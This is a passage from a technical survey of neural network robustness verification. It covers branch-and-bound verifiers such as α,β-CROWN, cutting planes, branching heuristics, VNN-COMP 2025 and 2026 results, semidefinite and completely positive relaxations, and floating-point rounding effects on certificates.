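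The two-input example needs one split. The score is x₁ where x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ elsewhere, so the bound is 1 on each half of the square and certification at threshold 1.1 succeeds. Without the split, the triangle bound was 1.5.

### Bound, choose, split, prune

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the general branch-and-bound loop using a queue of open cases that initially holds only the whole input region.

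1. Take a case from the queue and compute an upper bound on its worst margin.
2. If the bound is negative, the case is finished. Drop it.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and add two cases to the queue, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. When the queue is empty, the classifier is certified.

Most verifiers run an attack before the loop, and any real input with a positive margin ends the search at once.

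With both inputs between −1 and 1, the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from earlier has a true maximum of 2. The triangle bound is 3, which is above the threshold of 2.1, so the program has to split. If the first neuron is off, the score is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so this case is finished. If the first neuron is on, the bound is still 3, and the program splits again on the second neuron. The score is then 2x₁ if the second neuron is on and x₁ + x₂ if it is off, both at most 2. The search took two splits and five bounds.

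On real networks the trees are larger. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, on five networks that classify digits or photographs and recorded tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 cases. These trees are tiny compared with the number of possible on/off patterns, because most branches end long before the verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off.

When triangle bounds are solved exactly, a split can only tighten the bound. α-CROWN tunes its lines again for each case, so its bound occasionally gets worse. On four of the five networks, the bound never worsened along at least 97% of the paths from the root of the tree to a leaf. On the fifth, the figure was 72%, although most of the worsening was local. Ren and colleagues used this regularity to save work with a program that fixes several neurons at once, jumps down a path until it reaches a finished case, and then searches backwards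 for the point where the bound first became negative. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 digit and photograph tasks.

### Why the cases multiply

Each split fixes the state of one neuron and may leave all the others unstable. With k unstable neurons, the tree can grow to 2^k leaves, so one more unstable neuron can double the work. Mao and colleagues' partition theorem guarantees that some finite set of pieces gives exact bounds, but not that the set is small.

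A larger ε raises k. By the linear formula, a first-layer neuron is unstable when its input at the centre is closer to zero than ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 neurons, each neuron's absolute weights sum to 20, and the inputs at the centre are spread evenly between −5 and 5. About 40 neurons are unstable at ε = 0.01 and about 80 at ε = 0.02, so doubling the radius squares the number of patterns, from about 2^40 to 2^80. The growth is usually faster in deeper layers, because the computed ranges widen as well.

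Ordinary training does not keep k small. Its loss measures only how well the network classifies the training examples, so it does not penalize neurons for sitting near their switching points or having large weights. In tests on digit networks by Salman and colleagues, the exact solver found only upper and lower limits on the failure rate of the ordinarily trained network, but it found the exact rate for the network trained on a bound, at a radius more than three times as large.

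The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how a network computes it. If a ReLU neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs z. But a network can also compute z as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which uses two unstable neurons. A benchmark called Relusplitter makes existing verification tasks harder by destabilising neurons in a similar way, without changing what the network computes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the benchmark's tasks and the second-best program settled 35%.

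### Split constraints as multipliers

Splitting a neuron makes it linear and confines the inputs to one side of a boundary. Bound propagation accounts for the linearity without extra computation, but it does not enforce the boundary, because its last step maximises a linear function over the whole input ball.

In the two-input example this does no harm, since x₁ and x₂ are at most 1 on the entire square. It does cause harm on the earlier ball of radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.4) if yes is the correct answer and the threshold is 0.38, so that the certificate needs a lower bound on the score. With α = 1, the unsplit neuron already gave the exact minimum, 0.4. If a program splits the neuron anyway, the score in the off case is x₂, and the smallest x₂ in the ball is 0.2. This bound is worse than the one before the split because it comes from inputs with x₂ < x₁, where the neuron is on.

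β-CROWN, published in 2021, brings the constraint back with a multiplier, much as Wong and Kolter's dual does for the triangle. In the off case x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) with any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression:

score = x₂ ≥ x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂) = βx₁ + (1 − β)x₂

The bound is 0.2 at β = 0, 0.4 at β = 1, and 0.2 at β = 2. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so a program can tune it by gradient ascent together with the slopes α and stop at any time. In the backward pass, the program adds β to the coefficient of the split neuron's input. Once the program has fixed every neuron, the best multipliers reproduce the optimum of the linear program for that pattern, which makes the method complete.

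β-CROWN's practical gain is speed. *Fast and Complete*, the 2020 paper that introduced α-CROWN, had moved branch and bound to graphics processors, but it left the split constraints out of its bounds and so needed a linear-programming solver for completeness. Li and colleagues point out that a search that bounds thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor would spend its time waiting for such a solver, which runs mostly on an ordinary processor. With β-CROWN, all cases share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the values of α and β, so a program can stack the cases and bound them together with a few large matrix products. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the library under α,β-CROWN can handle up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

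### Cuts and clipping

Branch and bound is faster when each bound is tighter. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but the relaxation can violate. The joint inequality that k-ReLU finds for the pair of neurons above is a cut that gives the exact maximum of 2, so it replaces both splits. GCP-CROWN (2022) lets a verifier add arbitrary cuts to bound propagation, each with its own multiplier.

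Someone still has to find useful cuts. BICCOS (2024) takes them from the search itself. Suppose the program has finished the case where neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off and neuron 3 is on. No counterexample has this pattern, so the on/off variables δ of any counterexample satisfy

δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) + δ₃ ≤ 2

The relaxation allows the δ's to be fractions, and the inequality removes points such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), where the left side is 2.7. If the proof does not depend on neuron 3, the shorter cut δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) ≤ 1 is also valid and removes more points. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the cuts tighten the bounds at the root of the tree and reduce the depth below it. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a related technique from logic solvers, recording combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skipping every later case that contains one.

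*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shrinks the region instead. Only inputs where the upper bound exceeds the threshold can be counterexamples, so the program can discard the rest. In the two-input example, the bound (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 exceeds 1.1 only where x₁ + x₂ > 1.2. Since neither input is above 1, both must be above 0.2. On the smaller square from 0.2 to 1, the neuron's input ranges only from −0.8 to 0.8, and the triangle bound drops from 1.5 to 1.4. Clipping again raises the lower limit on each input to 0.4 and reduces the bound to 1.3. After five rounds, the square has shrunk to the corner (1, 1), where the score is 1. This is below the threshold, so the certificate is complete without a split.

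α,β-CROWN uses clipping alongside splits. Its developers state in the 2025 competition report that clipping reduced problem size and running time by more than half on proofs that a neural controller keeps a physical system stable. For small networks, they still use a mixed-integer solver, with neuron ranges that α-CROWN has first tightened.

### Which neuron to split

The order of the splits can greatly change the size of the tree, especially near the root, where a poor choice doubles the work for everything below. Testing every neuron would take too long, so programs estimate which split will help most. BaBSR, a rule from 2020, scores each unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it should improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), from 2021, uses those scores to make a shortlist, then splits each neuron on it and computes the resulting bounds. FSB is the standard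 rule in α,β-CROWN.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look one level further. For each of 10 to 15 candidates, their program simulates the split and a second split in each half, and bounds the results. It does this only at the top of the tree, then returns to the faster rule. In the version for Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, a split that stabilises p other neurons in one half and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each half scores 2.3, and one that stabilises nine and one scores 0.8, so the rule favours balanced trees. If the simulations show that a neuron is always on in both halves of a split, it is always on without the split too, and the program never has to split it.

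The results depend heavily on the verifier. In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved tasks on one benchmark from 30 to 47 out of 235, a 57% gain and the largest in the paper. On another benchmark, the count rose from 82 to 94 with one base rule and stayed at 80 with another. On the three largest digit networks, it changed by at most six tasks and sometimes fell. In α,β-CROWN, the new rule settled 619 of 1,072 tasks and FSB settled 617, but the average time on tasks that needed splitting fell by 15% to 24%. Lookahead slows down easy tasks and speeds up hard ones. One easy task went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, and one hard task went from 538 seconds to 66.

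Other branching rules from 2026 use the last failed bound to choose which neuron to split. Propagating the bound back to the input gives a linear function, and the signs of its coefficients identify the corner of the box where it is largest. Li and colleagues run the real network at that corner. If the margin there is positive, they have a counterexample. If not, some relaxed neurons must be wrong at that input, and their method, DRG-BaB, splits the one whose error contributes most. Of the two neurons in their earlier comparison, the one with range −2 to 18 has an error of 1 when its input is 8, and the one with range −4 to 4 has an error of 2 when its input is 0. DRG-BaB splits the second, whereas a rule based on width would split the first.

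*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger attack to help choose splits. It writes each neuron's input as p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0, so the neuron's output is exactly p. A nonlinear solver searches over these variables, and because the encoding is exact, any solution it finds corresponds to a real input. The on/off pattern of the neurons at the best input found so far helps choose the next split. E-Globe stops once the attack's margin and the certified bound are within a small tolerance of each other, so it is formally incomplete and can leave a case undecided when the worst margin is almost zero.

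### The 2025 competition

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these programs. In 2025 it had 16 benchmarks in its regular track and 9 in its extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. Teams choose from a few rented machines of equal cost, each with at most one graphics processor. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for a wrong one, then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100. The highest possible total in the 2025 regular track was therefore 1,600.

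The table shows the regular track of 2025, with each program's place in the following year's edition.

| Program | Score 2025 | Tasks settled, of 2,699 | Place 2025 | Place 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 6 | 11 |
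| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 7 | 12 |

α,β-CROWN lost one point on a benchmark of indoor scenes, where PyRAT settled one more task, and 32 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes. There NNV, which uses a statistical method with no absolute guarantee on large networks, declared 190 of 200 tasks safe. Under an alternative rule with a small numerical tolerance, 19 of those answers were wrong, and α,β-CROWN had the full 1,600. SobolBox samples inputs and proves nothing, so its "safe" answers are well-informed guesses. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best programs are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

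The total of 2,575 out of 2,699 makes the field look slightly better than it is, because 1,080 of the tasks come from the small sentence classifiers. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks from both tracks. Unsettled tasks are mostly timeouts but may include errors and answers of "unknown".

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
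| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
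| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Exact verification has become faster since Reluplex, which needed 110 hours for 41 proofs of a single property. In 2025, three programs settled all 186 aircraft tasks in the first row, with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The results on the residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, call for more caution. Their designers trained them with CROWN bounds, and the benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can certify. The 71 open tasks therefore come from a set of 200 hard ones, and the 100 proofs do not show how the method performs on ordinary networks of this size. The transformer benchmark applies a similar filter and also drops images on which an attack succeeds, so its 75 open tasks have neither a proof nor a known counterexample. Other programs did much worse on such networks. On TinyImageNet, NeuralSAT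 settled 153 tasks, PyRAT 103, CORA 5 and NNV 1.

VGG-16 has no open tasks, even though it is by far the largest network, with 138 million parameters. It has only 18 tasks, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers. When few inputs change, few neurons switch on or off, so the network's size matters much less.

### The 2026 competition

The seventh edition had 13 programs, 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and 3,618 tasks. The organisers presented the results on 24 July 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN in first place again. Vision transformers, VGG-16 and an object detector moved from the extended to the regular track, which means at least half the participants had voted for them.

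A newcomer called vibecheck took second place. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the methods described so far, including bounds tighter than intervals, tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. It finished ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which had been in development for years. The success of an AI-written verifier suggests that the known techniques are now understood well enough to reassemble quickly.

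The ninth-place entry, SuperSimple, does no splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if all three fail. Its developer entered it as a baseline, partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It still beat four programs, including nnenum, which had settled every aircraft task the year before.

### Spreading the work over several processors

The competition machines have one graphics processor with at most 24 GB of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two processors with 48 GB each. Their first method divides both the weights and the coefficients of the backward pass between the processors. On the network with 262,144 hidden neurons, this reduced the peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the method has to use intervals for some hidden neurons, which made the bounds very loose.

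The second method divides only the weights. Each processor stores half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before using it, and then deletes the full copy. The bounds are identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide fully connected networks.

Neither saving carries over to branch and bound. In a test that processed 4,096 cases at a time on a digit network with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes α about 1.5 GB. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on one processor and 1,541 MB on each of two, because each processor held a full set of slopes. An early run that seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for two processors had compared different workloads. The method produced a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 residual network, although α-CROWN did the same without any splits.

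Using two processors has so far made some one-pass bounds possible on wider networks, but it has not made complete verification faster or extended it to larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes between processors. Dividing the queue should also speed up the search, because the cases in it are independent. It would not shorten the tree, though, so in the worst case each doubling of processors would let the search handle only about one more unstable neuron in the same time.

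### Where complete answers are routine, rare and absent

Verification programs routinely give complete answers for networks with a handful of inputs, such as controllers, even when the network is large. In one 2025 benchmark, three programs settled all 21 tasks on generators that turn five numbers into a picture and have up to 68 million parameters. Programs also routinely give complete answers for fully connected and small convolutional classifiers with up to about a million parameters, provided that few neurons are unstable in the region. This second group includes the malware classifiers, which have about 4,000 inputs.

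For networks with several million parameters and thousands of inputs, complete answers are common only if the network was trained on a bound and the radius is small. They are rare for networks trained on attacks. Of De Palma's four attack-trained teachers, only the TinyImageNet one, at ε = 1/255, was certified on more than 2% of the images.

Transformer verification lags further behind. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers replaced a standard operation with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, more than a third of the selected tasks at ε = 1/255 remained unresolved. No benchmark in the 2025 or 2026 edition requires a proof about a whole language model. The sentence benchmark covers only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes a language model's output as input.

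## Making semidefinite certificates scale, 2020 to 2026

Branch and bound makes up for a loose bound by splitting the problem into cases. The second SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues gives a much tighter bound before any splitting, but in 2018 it was practical only for small networks. Since 2020, researchers working on SDPs have mostly tried to keep the tight bound while avoiding most of the computation.

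### What the matrix costs

The SDP's matrix has one row for the constant 1, one for each input and one for each neuron. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 neurons needs a matrix with 985 rows and almost a million entries. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) puts this close to the limit of the best general-purpose solvers.

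These solvers must keep every eigenvalue of the matrix non-negative, and just factorising a matrix with n rows takes about n³ operations. Doubling the size of the network therefore multiplies the work of each step by about eight. In the worst case, memory grows as n⁴ and total time as n⁶. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

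### One eigenvector per step

As with Wong and Kolter's dual, any permitted set of multipliers proves a bound for the SDP. The two-input example needs only one multiplier. Its SDP bound came from writing the score as (1 + p + q)/2, where p = x₁ + x₂ − 1, q = 2c − (x₁ − x₂) and p² + q² ≤ 1. For any s > 0, (p − s)² ≥ 0 gives p ≤ s/2 + p²/(2s), and the same holds for q. Adding the two gives

score ≤ ½(1 + s + 1/(2s))

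The bound is 1.25 at s = 1 and 1.2125 at s = 0.8. Its minimum, 1.207 at s = 1/√2, is the SDP's optimum.

A real network has thousands of multipliers. Dathathri and colleagues search for good ones as follows:

1. CROWN computes limits for every neuron, and the program rescales each neuron's range to run from −1 to 1. If there are N inputs and neurons in total, their squares and that of the constant 1 add up to at most N + 1.
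2. The program multiplies each constraint by its multiplier and adds the results to the margin. This gives a constant plus a quadratic expression in the N + 1 numbers, whose weights form a matrix M.
3. The margin is then at most the constant plus ½(N + 1) times the largest eigenvalue of M, or the constant alone if that eigenvalue is negative.
4. The matching eigenvector shows how the bound changes with each multiplier. The program adjusts the multipliers, sets negative ones to zero, and repeats.

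The program finds the eigenvector with the Lanczos method, which uses only products of M with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a few runs through the network. The program never has to store M, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The Lanczos method approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so stopping it early could give a bound that is too low and certify a false claim. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use an exact method to compute the eigenvalue for the final certificate. On a large convolutional network this took five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

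They tested networks trained without regard to certification. The accuracies are percentages of 500 test images.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Clean | Under attack | Certified, SDP | Certified, triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | about 1,000 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| Digits, convolutional | about 10,000 | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| Photographs, smaller convolutional | about 10,000 | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
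| Photographs, larger convolutional | about 20,000 | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

The 2018 solver certified 82% on the network in the first row, which has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The improvement to 91% comes mostly from better bounds on the neurons, which are computed with CROWN instead of the intervals used in 2018.

On one graphics processor, the method took up to 15 minutes per image for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 13 percentage points on the smaller network trained on photographs and 31 on the larger, and it grew in preliminary tests on bigger networks. The looseness of the bound, rather than memory, now limits the size of network the method can certify.

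The method can also bound quadratic functions of the outputs, which linear programs cannot do directly. Dathathri and colleagues certified that a digit-generating network's squared reconstruction error stays below a limit when its input code changes. The certified changes were about 50 times as large as those interval bounds could certify.

### A thin matrix

Any matrix without negative eigenvalues can be written as UUᵀ, where each row of U is the vector that stands for one number. The SDP's optimum in the two-input example needs only two columns:

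1 → (1, 0)
x₁ → (0.854, 0.354)
x₂ → (0.854, −0.354)
c → (0.354, 0.354)

The first column of U holds the values, and the second holds the sideways tilt that makes the SDP loose. With a single column there is no tilt, so the problem is the exact one. Chiu and Zhang optimise over U directly, so the eigenvalue condition holds automatically, and they allow only a few columns. For 1,000 neurons, ten columns give 10,000 unknowns instead of about 500,000.

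The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck at a local optimum, whose margin may be lower than the SDP's true maximum. Like a failed attack, that margin is not a certificate. Chiu and Zhang instead take the multipliers that the solver reports, set negative ones to zero, and put them into an eigenvalue bound like the one above, which is valid however poor the solver's solution is.

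If the bound is much higher than the solver's margin, the eigenvector shows how to improve U after adding a column, as long as no neuron's input is exactly zero at the solver's solution. Ten columns were always enough in the experiments, although a guarantee can require about √n. The certified bound cannot be tighter than the full SDP's, because the eigenvalue formula is the same for any number of columns.

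Chiu and Zhang tested the method on the three digit networks from Salman and colleagues' study of the convex relaxation barrier, but measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. On the network trained on attacked images, at radius 1.0, an attack failed to flip 774 of 1,000 correctly classified digits. The low-rank SDP certified 762 of them in 47 seconds per image, while α,β-CROWN certified 672 in 24 seconds per image. The best triangle program certified 209. At radius 1.5, the attack failed to flip 471 digits, of which the SDP certified 411 and α,β-CROWN 248. All programs ran on a laptop, and α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds. It was designed for much larger graphics processors.

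### Splitting by layers and multiplying inequalities

Each constraint in the SDP links only neighbouring layers, so most of the matrix's entries appear in no constraint. One can therefore replace the matrix with a smaller one for each pair of neighbouring layers and require these smaller matrices to agree where they overlap. A theorem about matrices with this pattern guarantees that the bound stays the same. For a digit network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, this replaces a matrix with 1,585 rows by one with 885 rows and seven with 201. If the work grows with the cube of a matrix's size, the smaller matrices take about a fifth as much work.

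Some of the saved time can be used for extra constraints. Besides the top edge of the triangle, researchers add products of known inequalities. In the two-input example, 1 − x₁ and c are never negative, so their product cannot be negative either, but the SDP's optimal solution gives it the value −0.073. Requiring (1 − x₁)c ≥ 0 and its mirror image, (1 − x₂)(c − x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0, lowers the SDP bound from 1.207 to 1.073. This is below the threshold of 1.1, so the classifier is certified without a split.

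A large network has too many such products to include them all. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, made room for more of them by solving fewer SDPs. Earlier methods solve one SDP per wrong class, or 99 per image for a dataset with 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues add a variable β for each wrong class, equal to 1 for the highest-scoring wrong class and 0 for the others, and maximise the sum of β times score. The relaxation allows fractional values of β, which may loosen the bound, but one SDP covers every wrong class.

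The method also eliminates each neuron that is always on by substituting the weighted sum it computes. This creates products between distant layers that the smaller matrices do not contain, so the method replaces those products with linear bounds.

| Network | One SDP for all classes | One SDP per class, split by layers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, nine layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | 25 of 96 certified, 98 minutes | 41 of 96, 9 minutes |
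| Digits, nine layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | 71 of 100, 84 minutes | 56 of 100, 15 minutes |
| Photographs with 100 classes, ε = 0.001 | 121 of 139, 35 minutes | 20 hours for the one image tried |

The times are per image. For ten classes, the combined SDP was slower, and on the smaller network it also certified fewer images. For 100 classes, it was about 35 times as fast, but that network classified only 139 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and ε was about a quarter of one brightness step. Combining the classes saves nothing for a yes/no classifier because there is only one wrong answer.

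### One extra parameter per layer

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the SDP to derive a tighter linear bound for bound propagation when the input region is an ℓ2 ball, without solving the SDP.

CROWN handles an ℓ2 ball badly because it draws its lines for the box around the ball. Suppose the inputs z₁, …, zₙ of n neurons lie in a ball of radius ρ around 0, and the score is the sum of the neurons' outputs. The surrounding box lets every zᵢ reach ρ at once, and its corners are √n · ρ from the centre. The top edge of each triangle is (zᵢ + ρ)/2, so

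score ≤ ½(z₁ + … + zₙ) + ½nρ

A better constant follows from the ball itself. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and for any point in the ball the absolute values add up to at most √n · ρ. Hence

score ≤ ½(z₁ + … + zₙ) + ½√n · ρ

The slopes are the same, but the constant is √n times smaller. In both formulas, the sum of the z's contributes at most ½√n · ρ. With 10,000 neurons and ρ = 1, the bound falls from 5,050 to 100. The bound of 100 is exact, because the score reaches 100 when every zᵢ is 0.01.

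For a ball around another centre ẑ, the method uses a multiplier λ > 0. Inside the ball, ½λ(ρ² − |z − ẑ|²) is never negative, so adding it to the score cannot lower the maximum. The maximisation then splits into one small problem per neuron, each with a simple formula. Every λ gives a valid constant, and the program tunes one λ per layer together with the slopes α. Chiu and colleagues proved that the constant is the best possible for a single layer and a ball centred on 0. They have no such proof for other centres or deeper networks.

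The largest network tested has 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The tests used 200 images at ℓ2 radius 8/255, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by up to eight brightness steps or spread a change of the same ℓ2 length over many values.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 seconds |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 seconds |
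| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 seconds |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 seconds for all images |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 seconds |

Accuracy under attack was 72.5%, so SDP-CROWN left 9 percentage points undecided, while β-CROWN and BICCOS, which also split cases, left more than 66. The Lipschitz product did so well because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to keep it small, so the results do not show how SDP-CROWN would do on an ordinarily trained network. The argument about the corners also does not apply to ℓ∞ balls, which are themselves boxes.

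### Calling the SDP only when needed

Many images do not need a tight bound, so Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run the SDP only on images that a linear bound leaves undecided. On a 500-neuron digit network trained with the first SDP, the linear bound certified 42% of images at ε = 0.1. Adding the SDP raised this to 88%, and the average time per image was 191 minutes, compared with 329 for running the SDP on every image. On a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the linear bound certified 82%, and the average time fell to 59 minutes.

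A cascade cuts running time by roughly the share of images that the faster method certifies, so it helps least on networks with a loose linear bound. Leaving out constraints that barely affect the bound reduced the first network's time further, to 111 minutes. But the baseline was slow. Raghunathan and colleagues had reported 25 minutes per image for networks of this size in 2018.

*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) added a step between the linear bound and the SDP. The SDP requires its matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which implies that the square of the entry for x·y is at most the entry for x² times the entry for y². The new method adds only this condition to the triangle relaxation, for at most 32 products per hidden layer. On a 500-neuron network like the first one above, the triangle relaxation certified 12% of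 images, the new method 52% in about 19 seconds, and the full SDP 86% in 329 minutes. Running the three in sequence for each wrong class also certified 86%, in 71 minutes, or 45 minutes when the SDP left out constraints that barely affect its bound.

### Tables without negative entries

The SDP is loose because contributions from different columns of the thin matrix can cancel. A real neuron satisfies c(c − a) = 0, with a = x₁ − x₂, because one factor is always zero. In the SDP's solution, the vectors for c and c − a are (0.354, 0.354) and (0.354, −0.354). Both are nonzero, but their dot product is zero because the two columns contribute 0.125 and −0.125.

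If U had no negative entries, its columns could not cancel. A matrix that equals UUᵀ for such a U is called completely positive. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that requiring the matrix to be completely positive makes the relaxation exact. They rewrite the problem so that every number in the list is non-negative. For each neuron, the list contains both c and c − a, and extra variables such as 1 − x₁ measure the distance to each limit.

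A completely positive matrix is essentially a weighted average of tables, each made from one list of non-negative numbers. If the product c(c − a) averages to zero and is never negative, it must be zero in every list. The linear equations also hold in every list, because the constraints set the average of their squared errors to zero. Every list therefore describes a real run of the network, and the average margin of real runs cannot exceed the exact worst case.

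The problem is convex, and its objective and other constraints are linear, so all the difficulty comes from requiring the matrix to be completely positive. Solving the problem would answer any verification question exactly, so it must be NP-hard. Even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces this condition with the easily checked requirement that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues and no negative entries. Every completely positive matrix meets this requirement, but so do some other matrices with five or more rows. In the two-input example, requiring non-negative entries adds exactly the products of inequalities from before, so the bound is 1.073 instead of the exact value, 1.

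In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) solve this relaxation with a two-column matrix. Checking the result is harder than for the ordinary SDP because many entries of the matrix are zero at the solution, so many different sets of multipliers fit it equally well. The set that the solver returns may fail to prove the bound even when another would succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the sets that fit for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is optimal.

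The tests used random networks with two inputs. On one with a single hidden layer of ten neurons, the two-column method matched the exact solver in 95% of the tests. Across all sizes, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the check never passed a wrong solution. But the check is an SDP as large as the original, so the method does not yet scale. It is unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

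### Where branch and bound is still ahead

Because SDP-CROWN uses only one parameter per layer, it can be much less precise than the SDP. On a small fully connected digit classifier at ℓ2 radius 1.0, it certified 32.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each. β-CROWN and its versions with cutting planes certified 36% to 41% in three to five minutes each. The low-rank SDP certified 53%, within a point of the 54% of images that withstood the attack, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for every other network in the comparison.

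For ℓ∞ balls, SDPs help least on networks trained with a bound. Few neurons are unstable in these networks, so splitting finishes quickly and linear bounds are fairly tight. The certified accuracy of the second-order cone method of Maleki, Sadig and colleagues was mostly within two percentage points of α,β-CROWN's on such networks, but the method took 305 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, against 120 for α,β-CROWN. Its clearest advantage came on two digit-classification networks tested at a larger radius than they were trained for. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory there on a 12 GB GPU, while the cone method certified 7% to 8% of images. An attack failed to change the classification of about a third of all the images.

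SDPs are also incomplete on their own, so Boyer and colleagues suggest using theirs inside a branch-and-bound search. Each split makes more neurons stable, so the matrices would shrink as the search goes deeper, and tighter bounds should reduce the number of splits.

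## Whether the certificate holds for the program that runs, 2020 to 2026

Every certificate so far concerns a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every addition and multiplication. The common float32 format keeps about seven decimal digits, float64 about sixteen and float16 about three. Most verifiers also compute in float32 or float64. Rounding can therefore invalidate a certificate by making the verifier's upper bound on the margin too low, or by raising the deployed network's margin above a bound that is correct for the real-number network.

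### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and for some input the last layer must add 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 100 and −100. The true score is 1. If the threshold is 0.9 and the correct answer is yes, the margin is −0.1, so the classifier is right.

Suppose each sum is rounded to three significant digits. Adding 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 100 and −100 in that order gives 0.6, 1, 101 and finally 1, with no rounding needed, and the answer is yes. If 100 comes first, adding 0.3 gives 100.3, which rounds to 100. The other 0.3 and the 0.4 are lost in the same way, so subtracting 100 leaves 0 and the answer is no. In exact arithmetic, the sum is 1 in either order.

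Float32 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It cannot store 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. When the running total is around 100, one addition can be off by about 0.000004. A verifier certifies an example whenever its bound is below zero, however slightly, so some certified margins may be smaller than the rounding error. Rounding does not affect the certificate for the two-input example with threshold 1.1, because its margin is −0.1 and float32 changes the score by less than a ten-millionth.

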